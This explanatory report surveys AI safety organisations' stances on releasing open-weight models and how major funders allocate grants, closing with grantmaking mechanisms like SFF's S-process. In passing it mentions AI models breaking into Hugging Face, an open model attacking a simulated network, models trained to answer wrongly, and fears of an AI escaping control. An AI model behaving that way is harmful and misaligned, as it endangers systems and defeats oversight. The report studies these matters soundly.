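*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that asked experts about publishing models. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations, 51 replied. The survey listed 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. One statement was that these labs "should not open-source powerful models, unless they can demonstrate" that doing so is sufficiently safe.

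Of the 51 experts, 29 strongly agreed and 14 somewhat agreed (84% in total), one was neutral, and seven (14%) disagreed. The statement was still one of the five most disputed, because on average fewer than 5% of respondents disagreed with an item. Fewer experts, 39 of the 51, agreed with a more specific rule that companies should strongly consider offering powerful models only through an API.

Most of these experts put the burden of proof on the developer, but the statement left "powerful" and "sufficiently safe" undefined, so the result doesn't show how many models they would have kept private. Someone who expected nearly every model to pass could have agreed with it. Schuett and colleagues, then of the Centre for the Governance of AI, picked the experts themselves, partly by availability, so the sample may not represent the wider AI safety community. The experts answered before Meta published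 Llama 2, and long before an open model could attack a simulated company network by itself.

According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a review of research in the field, the prevailing view was that publishing models posed no significant risk at the time. People can hold this view and still want proof that stronger models are safe.

Later surveys give less direct evidence. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. A reader who explored the data found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. Support for a pause is weak evidence of views on open weights, since a person may want companies to stop building stronger models and still want the existing ones to be public.

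*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group, carried out in the summer of 2024. The team emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents were AI researchers in general, most of them at universities. When asked what one thing worried them most, about 11% described deliberate misuse, about 4% named alignment and control, just under 4% named concentration of power, and 3% named existential risk. All the main fears in the dispute over open weights are therefore also present outside the AI safety community, but none dominates.

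### What the organisations propose

Some organisations have a stated position on open weights. For others, a position follows only from a wider proposal.

Anthropic wants open models tested before release. Its July 2026 statement calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says testing should establish whether the more capable ones pose an extra risk. Alexander finds this ambiguous. He writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic did not say what should happen then.

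The Centre for the Governance of AI's best-known position comes from a 2023 paper in which Seger and colleagues opposed publishing future models above some level of danger, at least at first. They did not specify that level.

In March 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded to a US government agency's request for comments on open weights. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) says that the systems that existed then probably did not pose catastrophic risks, but that nobody could reliably rule out unexpected abilities in a trained model. It calls for robust evaluations to determine whether releasing a model's weights is safe.

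MIRI has since proposed halting the development of more capable AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty, initially between the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. GPT-4, from 2023, is thought to have used more than ten times that. The summary does not mention open weights, but the limit would prevent anyone from training a new leading model to release. The treaty would also move any cluster of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Lambert guessed that an open model with eight trillion weights would need about 100 such chips, so under the treaty people could run it only in a monitored facility.

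The treaty would do much less about models that are already public. *Deep Ignorance* tried to restore dangerous knowledge to a model with 6.9 billion weights by training it on 300 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that takes about 10^19 operations, roughly a thousandth of the level at which the treaty would start monitoring training. This fits MIRI's priorities, since the treaty is mainly meant to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

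PauseAI, a campaign group, also leaves open weights out of its proposal. The October 2024 version would require an international agency to approve large training runs and model deployments (PauseAI, 2024). Developers could train systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee the systems' safety. One test of "more powerful" is having over a trillion weights, so the rule would cover Kimi K3 whether or not Moonshot published it. PauseAI also wants developers to be liable for crimes that people commit with their models. That would be especially hard on developers of open models, who cannot monitor users or cut them off.

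ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that ControlAI considers the risk of extinction to be concentrated in superintelligent systems. A similar plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. A prohibition would rule out publishing a superintelligent model, but it would not by itself settle whether weaker models should be published.

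EleutherAI and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, signed Microsoft's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes prohibiting them and asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Signatories did not commit to publishing every model, and OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their best models closed. EleutherAI's own releases are therefore stronger evidence of its position than its signature.

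The Center for AI Safety and the research non-profit FAR.AI are harder to classify. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety helped write the list of 16 open problems in making open models safer. FAR.AI's website hosts the talk in which Casper urges the AI safety community to do more about the risks of open models. Neither the list nor the talk commits these organisations to a policy on release.

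| Organisation | Position on open weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Release | Stated, and it publishes its own models |
| Goodfire | Release | Signed the 2026 letter |
| Anthropic | Test first | Stated in 2026 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Restrict above a threshold | Stated in a 2023 paper |
| MIRI | Test first | Stated in 2024 |
| MIRI | Ban on new leading models | Implied by its proposed halt |
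| PauseAI | Restrict above a threshold | Implied by its 2024 proposal |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligent models | Implied by its wider campaign |
| Center for AI Safety | Unclassified | Staff research on safeguards |
| FAR.AI | Unclassified | Talk by an outside researcher |

None of these positions would ban all open models. The organisations that favour the strictest rules mostly want to stop companies from building certain models at all, so publishing is a secondary concern for them.

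### How soon will very capable AI arrive?

Schuett and colleagues did not ask the experts for their reasons, so the beliefs behind each side are easier to find in its members' writing.

Mowshowitz thinks most advocates of open weights, including those in industry, do not expect AI to become much more capable than it is now. If they are right, publishing weights is mainly about price, privacy and letting people adapt a model to their needs. He quotes an OpenAI employee who says that nobody can consistently expect human-level AI and favour open source. Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far, because a person can support publishing models up to some level of capability.

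*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is most concerned about AI that could do all human intellectual work, but still argues that releasing much weaker models would probably do more good than harm.

Expectations about the pace of progress also change how people read a safety test. OpenAI found that even its altered version of gpt-oss stayed below the "High" risk level. Someone who expects slow progress can see this as a good reason to publish, since the result should hold for years and OpenAI can test the next model too. Someone who expects fast progress will worry that people will soon find better ways to train the weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw once it has released them.

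A commenter on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* cites the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta published in July 2024 with 405 billion weights. Some months later, people had since learned how to train such a model to reason through problems at length. The commenter concludes that the decision to publish a model should depend on how much computing went into it and how well it predicts text, because both indicate what later training could bring out.

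The same example also supports the other side. By the time anyone could have upgraded Llama 3, DeepSeek had published R1, which could already reason this way and was much cheaper to run, so the upgrade would have added little risk. Old weights are most worrying if abilities improve quickly but no better open model replaces the old ones.

### Which danger is worst?

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed Claude Mythos 5 in some of AISI's hacking tests. This is bad news for someone who mainly fears misuse, because criminals can now have this ability without a provider watching them. Someone more worried about concentrated power may welcome it, since Anthropic and its chosen partners no longer have the ability to themselves.

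People who worry most about losing control of AI can support or oppose open release, depending on whether they care more about outside research or about being able to shut a model down. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* says its author expects to oppose publishing the most capable models, but might favour it if researchers had basically solved misalignment, depending on the danger from biological weapons.

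People who fear concentrated power also disagree about open release, because they disagree about whose power is the problem. Anthropic says its main concern is that authoritarian governments will use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or to repress their own people. It considers open weights irrelevant to this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for China's army, so it wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Buterin and Konwinski also worry about companies and governments in democratic countries, whose power is not weakened by export controls on chips. They see open models as a way to keep some AI out of those organisations' control.

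### Who can be trusted with the weights?

Fine-tuning easily removes most safeguards, so people who trust the leading laboratories conclude that the weights should stay on their computers. People who distrust the laboratories can point out that a company can retrain its own model just as easily, and that outsiders might never know. Keeping the weights private protects the public from misuse by strangers, but not by the company or a government that takes control of it.

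Commercial interests add to the distrust. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* finds it suspicious that leading AI companies, and employees who own large stakes in them, agree that open models would be disastrous. Mowshowitz is just as suspicious of the companies behind the July letter. He argues that Nvidia and Microsoft want other companies' models to become cheap and interchangeable while keeping their own most valuable products closed.

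Views of government also divide people, especially those who might otherwise accept tests before release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that such rules are less even-handed than they look. Laws often exempt models below some threshold, but open models keep improving and eventually cross it, as they have in the European Union. Their developers then face uncertain liability under standards based mostly on the practices of closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control how people use their models. People who expect regulators to correct this see a reason to write better tests, while those who don't see mandatory testing as a delayed ban.

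Distrust of companies and governments can also change whether the expected benefits of open release outweigh the expected deaths. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* says that if they seemed likely to handle future risks reasonably, publishing models that help amateurs make biological weapons would probably not be worth the harm. It predicts that they will fall short, and so places a high value on outside research. A reader could accept all of the post's estimates of the danger from biological weapons and still oppose release because they trust companies and governments more.

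### Will society react in time?

Alexander cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, along with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19, as evidence that people resist preparing for a disaster but act forcefully once one has begun. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the weak reaction to the break-in makes it more likely that society will not respond seriously until people get hurt or something catastrophic happens.

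The political response gives each of them some support. Two members of Congress soon introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them, Ted Lieu, cited the break-in as a reason for it. But the bill would still have to become law and then be enforced.

The two sides also interpret Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at a simulated attack differently. If governments react quickly, a model that usually fails may give them a useful warning before reliable attacks are possible. If they react slowly, the warning may do little good, since the stronger K3.1 Pro was public by November.

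A disaster might also make society's decisions worse. One commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* thinks COVID-19 made people more reactive and less able to think clearly, and fears that a wave of biological attacks would do the same just as governments faced difficult choices about AI. Another commenter expects an open model to escape human control and wants some people to oppose open releases publicly now, so that others will listen to them after something goes wrong.

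## Which kinds of work have funders paid for?

The largest AI safety grants pay for research, training and data collection by organisations that take no side on open weights. Funders have given much less to policy groups that favour restriction and to people who publish open models or tools. Funders also pay for research on making open models safer, though usually as part of a larger grant. Their records do not show an exact split, because most grants support a whole organisation, which then decides how to spend the money.

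### How much the main funders give

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that this rose to $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

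Other counts for 2025 differ because they cover different sets of grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, counts about $400 million in public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a research training programme, puts the technical safety team's grants alone at more than $150 million. Coefficient Giving's description of its $351 million total does not mention policy work, so the total may leave out some of the grants most directly relevant to open release.

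The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, roughly $29 million of it for work on AI. SFF's giving has varied from year to year. The main round in 2024 came to $19.01 million. The two rounds in 2023 came to $42.29 million, including $9.62 million that a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants organised, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. For 2026, SFF planned to recommend between $20 million and $40 million.

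The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. It made 141 grants worth $5,363,105 over 11 months, according to its most recent payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). It had paid out faster in the previous 16 months, making 327 grants worth $12.16 million, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund also became more selective, accepting about 37% of applications in the earlier period and 19% in the later one.

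The LTFF closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, which ran it. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing head says that other funders now make many grants of the same kind and that the managers thought they could do more good elsewhere. Grants to individuals and for-profit companies had also caused legal difficulties for the fund's parent charity. The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through a new joint programme, Lightcone Commons. The rest was to go to the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for the LTFF, which started with about $1 million.

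Several other funders are growing quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy to direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic $100 million. Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. Even so, Coefficient Giving probably accounts for more than half of the total and SFF for about 2%. In 2025 Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, more than double the previous year's amount, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That sum covers all its causes, including global health.

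### Policy groups that favour restriction

Tallinn, whose money pays for SFF's grants, publicly favours some restrictions on AI. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling, veto committees and off-switches. Tallinn also wants to support constructive projects, such as AI for healthcare. None of these priorities is specifically about open weights, but an off-switch would not work on a model that people run on their own machines.

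In 2025 SFF recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for stronger regulation. It recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, whose draft treaty would prevent anyone from training, and therefore releasing, a new leading model. SFF also recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the 2023 paper against releasing highly capable models. These four recommendations make up about 14% of the round.

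The year before, SFF recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). It recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted the government to license the most advanced AI, $142,000 for the AI Policy Institute, and $54,000 for MIRI. Together, the four recommendations made up about 11% of the round. Over the next year, MIRI's recommendation grew about thirtyfold, while the Action Fund's fell by more than half.

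Both percentages overstate how much SFF spent on restricting open models. It gave all this money as general support to organisations that also work on many other questions. Much of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Such pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's total and $696,000 of the Centre for the Governance of AI's. But a broader definition of restriction would raise the share. Counting Encode, another co-sponsor of SB 1047, would add $516,000 for 2025.

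SFF has also supported people more sceptical of regulation. It recommended $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally prefers lighter rules for technology companies.

In a separate 2024 round, SFF put $4.1 million into "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms built into AI chips that could enforce rules about how people use the chips. In principle, such a chip could limit what someone does with a downloaded model, which the model's developer cannot do. This would work only if most powerful chips had the mechanism and users could not disable it.

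Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, invited policy proposals in six areas, including international agreements, liability law and standards for AI companies. Coefficient Giving took no position on open release in the call, and it encouraged applicants from across the political spectrum, including people who disagreed with its staff.

One of its suggested topics was cybersecurity to stop thieves or foreign governments from stealing model weights. This work helps companies that want to keep their models closed, but supporters of open release can also value it, since they may want some models to stay private until testers have examined them.

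### EleutherAI and its funders

EleutherAI is the clearest case of AI safety funders considering an organisation that publishes open models. Leahy, who then led it, applied to the LTFF for money. The fund's managers rejected the application because they thought EleutherAI mostly did capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. But they told him they would be interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people.

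One of the managers later described this decision in an online discussion, partly to correct a story that had spread around EleutherAI that Open Philanthropy had refused the money because it did not fund alignment research at such an early, exploratory stage. The manager said that Open Philanthropy had never evaluated a grant to EleutherAI at that point, and that one of its employees had helped judge the application, but as a member of the LTFF.

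The LTFF and EleutherAI disagreed about what counts as safety work. EleutherAI trained and published language models so that outsiders could study them before more dangerous ones arrived. The fund's managers saw this mostly as helping people build stronger AI. Both descriptions fit the same models, since a researcher can use a published model to study deception and a company can build a product with it.

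EleutherAI found other donors when it became a non-profit in 2023. They included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the computing providers CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub (The Decoder, *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*). Until then, most contributors had done their research alongside full-time jobs, which EleutherAI said was unsustainable.

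Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,642,273 over four years (about $660,000 a year) for Nora Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, to do research and hire others to help. Biderman, who by then led EleutherAI, called applying "a really pleasant and very easy experience" and sensed no hostility towards the organisation.

Biderman said some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised that their organisation and EleutherAI had interests in common. According to Biderman, she and Belrose spent about half an hour explaining EleutherAI's research agenda and another half hour on what they wanted to do next, and by then people were already excited. Biderman remembered the grant as lasting three years, but Open Philanthropy recorded it as four.

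They had discussed several of EleutherAI's recent projects. One was a method for reading what a language model would predict at each layer, before its final output. In another, researchers trained models to give wrong answers in certain situations, then tested whether probes could still find the right answers in the models' activations. A third used sparse coding to find recognisable parts in a model's activations. That project moved to a community projects channel on EleutherAI's Discord server after a researcher opened a thread there, and three of the resulting paper's five authors chose to list EleutherAI as their affiliation.

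Participants in the same online discussion argued over credit for this last project. One thought that people at another laboratory, Apollo Research, had done most of the work and that EleutherAI had mainly supplied computing power. As the project shows, a funder may struggle to judge an open research group because volunteers come and go, and much of what they produce would not appear in a list of staff publications.

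The LTFF and Open Philanthropy were both willing to pay people at EleutherAI for research on understanding and controlling AI, but neither paid the group to train and publish larger models. Their decisions therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Open Philanthropy's short public description of its grant mentions no conditions on what EleutherAI could release.

Other foundations worried that EleutherAI might change as OpenAI did. When Biderman asks them for money, they want to know whether it will "pull an OpenAI", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Open Philanthropy had recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit that published most of its work.

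EleutherAI also had trouble keeping people. In The Living Library's excerpt of the article, Biderman says employees had tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By then, EleutherAI did not want to compete to build ever-larger models. The Omidyar Network had also joined Open Philanthropy in backing it.

### Tools for studying open models

Funders have also paid for tools that depend on public weights. In 2024 SFF recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore what researchers have found inside open models. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's research at Northeastern University on interpreting language models. The grant dates from May 2024 and followed an earlier one in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *Northeastern University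 — Large Language Model Interpretability Research*.

Bau also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs outside researchers' experiments on large open models. The project helps universities that cannot afford the chips to run a large model themselves. The US National Science Foundation supports it with $9 million.

None of these grants commits the funder to supporting the release of stronger models. Interpretability researchers can learn a lot from models that are already public, so a funder might pay for their work while hoping that companies keep the next generation private.

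### Safeguards for open models

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with grants mostly between $50,000 and $5 million. One area was "robust unlearning", or erasing dangerous knowledge, such as virology or ways to exploit software, from a model's weights. Another covered techniques such as circuit breaking, a defence that O'Brien and colleagues later combined with filtered training data.

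The call was mainly about AI that pursues goals nobody gave it, and unlearning was not presented there as a way to make open release safer. But a developer who wants to publish a model safely also needs to remove knowledge in a way that withstands attempts to restore it. Open Philanthropy did not mark unlearning as one of its favourite topics, though one of the topics it did mark included circuit breaking.

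Several of the other areas, including probes that might catch an AI misbehaving, required access to a model's internals. Open Philanthropy set Pythia, a family of models published by EleutherAI, as the minimum standard for people who wanted to design more transparent models. Even research with no stated connection to openness used open models.

FAR.AI received one of the larger grants in this area, although only part of it can have gone to safeguards for open models. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant was for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. Other backers that year included Schmidt Sciences and SFF, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) puts the total at more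 than $30 million.

FAR.AI and EleutherAI run the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, a programme for making open models safer from the first stage of training. The public description of FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant does not mention the accelerator, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money supports it.

At least one company has also begun to fund this kind of research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites work on finding hazardous text in huge training datasets without discarding large amounts of ordinary science. It cites *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues. Such grants could help pay for safeguards that companies have little commercial reason to develop on their own.

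### The largest grants take no side

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about 60 times EleutherAI's grant and more than four times SFF's whole 2025 round. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use an AI safely even if it is working against its developers. An initial $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

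This research could be useful whether companies publish their models or keep them private. A reliable way to align a model would make both choices safer, at least until someone retrained the open version. Redwood's methods are probably more useful for closed models, because many of the methods rely on monitoring that users of an open model can turn off. The grant still isn't an argument for restriction, because developers of open models also run them on their own computers before deciding whether to publish them.

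People on both sides cite Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what it had given in the previous four years. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22,732,096 in general support for October 2026, about a third of the $68 million. It also lists $2,740,000 from March for tracking data centres and $8,500,000 from April 2025.

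SFF's records also show a preference for work that does not depend on the outcome of the dispute. In 2025 it recommended $548,000 for the evaluator METR and $289,000 for the training programme MATS. The largest recommendation of the round was $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

Some of the money for biological defence may matter more to the dispute than any grant about openness, because better defences might make it safe to release a model that would be too dangerous today. Supporters of restriction want these defences just as much. SFF recommended $1.5 million in 2025 for SecureDNA, which checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and $754,000 for SecureBio's other work. Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by its autumn update.

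| Kind of work | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy favouring restriction | AI Policy Institute | SFF | $1,635,000 | 2025 |
| Policy favouring restriction | MIRI | SFF | $1,607,000, mostly matching | 2025 |
| Policy favouring restriction | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | SFF | $1,621,000 | 2024 |
| Open models or tools | EleutherAI | Open Philanthropy | $2,642,273 over four years | By February 2025 |
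| Open models or tools | Northeastern University | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 over two years | May 2024 |
| Open models or tools | Decode Research | SFF | $133,000 | 2024 |
| Safer open models, in part | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $28,675,000 over three years | September 2025 |
| No side | Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million | 2026 |
| No side | Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Over $70 million over two years | 2026 |
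| No side | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68 million over three years | 2026 |

Anyone turning these examples into percentages would have to guess. A general support grant may pay for a paper on licensing one month and a course for new researchers the next. Some grants are also missing from the public record. For example, 52 recipients of grants worth $1.41 million asked the LTFF not to include public reports about them in its report for January 2022 to April 2023. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not establish how much Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety through unpublished grants.

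### Who pays for openness?

The biggest funders of open AI are mostly outside the AI safety community. They tend to give reasons such as competition, scientific progress and public access, and are more likely to pay for the models themselves.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, committed $30 million in 2023 to start Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools. It had already set up a $35 million venture fund for start-ups that share its aims. Mozilla supported openness long before it took an interest in AI, beginning with its efforts to stop Microsoft from controlling how people used the web.

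Current AI is a partnership of governments, foundations and companies announced at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its supporters included the French government, Google and Salesforce. It began with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It pays for what it calls public-interest AI, which includes open data sets and tools as well as models, so not all of its money goes to publishing weights.

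In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced that they would give the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) $152 million over five years. The foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, with part of Nvidia's share in hardware and software. Ai2 is using the funding to build models for scientists and will publish the models' weights, training data and code. The project gets an average of about $30 million a year, more than 40 times the yearly amount of Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI.

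Beren's argument for open release is also an argument for this kind of support, since researchers can study how a fully open model developed as well as how it behaves. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, as Artzi noted.

Investors put in much larger sums and expect a return. Mistral, a French company that has published the weights of many of its models, raised about €385 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz in December 2023. It raised another €1.7 billion in September 2025, led by ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. A month later the American start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion, with Nvidia as lead investor, to build leading open-weight models. Each of the two later rounds was several times the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

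Investments are a less dependable source of open models than their size suggests. Companies publish weights when doing so helps them attract customers or compete with a stronger rival, and they can stop when it no longer helps. Mistral already keeps some of its models closed. A grant can require its recipient to publish, whereas investors may prefer a company to charge for its best work.

### What it costs to train an open model

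DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the open model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, roughly twice EleutherAI's grant. The company assumed that renting a chip costs $2 an hour, and left out salaries and all the experiments before the final run. A philanthropist who wanted to produce a similar model from scratch would have to pay for those too.

Meta reported that it used 30.84 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3 model, which it published in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, this would have cost about $62 million, nearly twice SFF's 2025 round. Meta's total capital spending, which goes mostly on data centres and equipment, was about $72 billion in 2025. That was about 200 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year, though only a fraction of Meta's spending paid for models anyone could download.

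Coefficient Giving could now afford to train an open model. The $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 would pay for about 16 training runs at the estimated price of Meta's, though a competitive model in late 2026 would probably cost more. None of its grants described above pays for such a run. The researchers it supports mostly study models that companies have published, so they would have fewer new ones to study if those companies stopped publishing them.

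## How do funders divide money when their advisers disagree?

How a funder combines its advisers' advice can change who gets the money. If the advisers vote, the money goes to applicants that most of them like, but if each adviser gets a budget, an applicant needs only one strong supporter.

### One officer, a committee or many regranters

At a large foundation, a programme officer usually specialises in one subject, investigates applicants and recommends grants, which a senior colleague or the donor can refuse. Coefficient Giving works roughly this way, and its staff do not settle disagreements by majority vote. A specialist can know a field better than a panel that meets a few times a year. But an officer who thinks open models are dangerous may turn down every laboratory that publishes them, and those laboratories must then find another funder, as EleutherAI did.

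A funder can leave the decision to a committee. Its members might score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those that average at least 2. If four members give a laboratory +3 and the fifth gives it −5, the average is 1.4 and the laboratory gets nothing. Averaging protects the funder from one member's enthusiasm, but it also favours applicants that no member strongly opposes.

In regranting, a funder gives people their own budgets and lets each of them make grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has about 40 such people, whom it calls speculators, with about $20 million between them. They make quick grants, and an application is guaranteed a place in SFF's main process only if a speculator has approved it. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications its advisers evaluated in past rounds had this approval.

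A regranter can be far more generous than other advisers. In 2024, a laboratory at the Australian National University had been awarded $480,000 in speculation grants before SFF's panel recommended $32,000 for it. Under SFF's rules, the laboratory was to receive the larger sum. Across the round, speculation grants exceeded the panel's recommendations by $850,000.

In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspects that "freewheeling regranting" has returned, as in 2022, when the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave many people money to distribute. Young asks which of those grants did the most harm. Funders would ideally answer this before handing out new budgets.

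### Budgets for worldviews

Coefficient Giving (2025) describes "worldview diversification" as essential to its grantmaking. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a particular kind of giving. One donor might think helping people alive today matters most, while another cares more about preventing human extinction.

The funder chooses the worldviews it finds plausible and sets a budget for each, taking into account how likely the worldview is to be right and how quickly its best grants will run out. Staff spend each budget by the standards of that worldview, so a malaria charity does not have to show that it reduces the risk of extinction.

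Coefficient Giving has mainly used the idea to divide money between causes such as global health, farm animal welfare and catastrophic risks. A funder could apply it to open weights by setting aside one budget for the case for restriction and another for the case for release. Adding five more advisers who favour restriction would not enlarge that side's budget, because the money is allocated by view, not by adviser. Someone still has to judge how plausible each view is, and that person probably favours one of them.

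### The S-process

SFF calls its advisers recommenders. It combines their judgements with a method called the S-process, in which the S stands for "simulation". Tallinn developed it with the researcher Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure and two others, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. A round works roughly like this:

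1. The funder chooses between four and twelve recommenders, who read the applications.
2. For each applicant, a recommender states how much good the first dollar would do and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. A small group might use its first $100,000 very well and have little use for a second.
3. The recommenders meet to discuss the applicants, then revise their numbers.
4. The funder draws up similar curves for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct a further dollar.
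5. Software uses the funder's curves to give each recommender a share of the budget. It then spends the shares in small amounts, with each recommender's next amount going wherever that person thinks it would do most good, given what everyone else has already paid for.
6. The funder looks at the result, can adjust it, and has the final say.

The curves in the second step require recommenders to say how much an applicant should get, not just whether it should get anything. They also show what recommenders would do with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could use them.

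The fourth step gives the funder a lot of power. Suppose Tallinn assigns a value of 10 to the first dollar one recommender directs and 5 to the first dollar another directs, with both values falling to zero at $1 million. The first recommender would then control two-thirds of a $1 million budget. SFF publishes the resulting grants but not these curves, so outsiders cannot tell how far Tallinn defers to any one person.

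Lightcone Commons, the joint programme that received some of the LTFF's remaining money, builds on the same technology. Several funders can take part, and each chooses which evaluators to follow. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their giving in that round. If one is giving $9 million and another $1 million, they pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards a $100,000 project. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders allocate to them. This rewards them for winning funders' trust, but they earn nothing directly for stopping a harmful grant.

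### A simplified example

In a hypothetical example, a funder has $1 million and two applicants, a group lobbying for restriction and a laboratory that publishes open models. Two of the funder's three recommenders value the first dollar to the group at 10 and the first dollar to the laboratory at 2. The third reverses these values. Each value falls in a straight line as the applicant receives more money, reaching zero at $1 million.

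If the two who agree control the whole budget, they fund the group first. Once it has received a fraction *g* of the million, they value its next dollar at 10 × (1 − *g*). The laboratory receives the rest of the million, so they value the laboratory's next dollar at 2 × *g*. They stop favouring the group when 10 × (1 − *g*) = 2 × *g*, so *g* is five-sixths and the group gets $833,000.

The funder could instead average the three sets of values. The first dollar is then worth 7.33 if it goes to the group and 4.67 if it goes to the laboratory. The same calculation gives the group $611,000.

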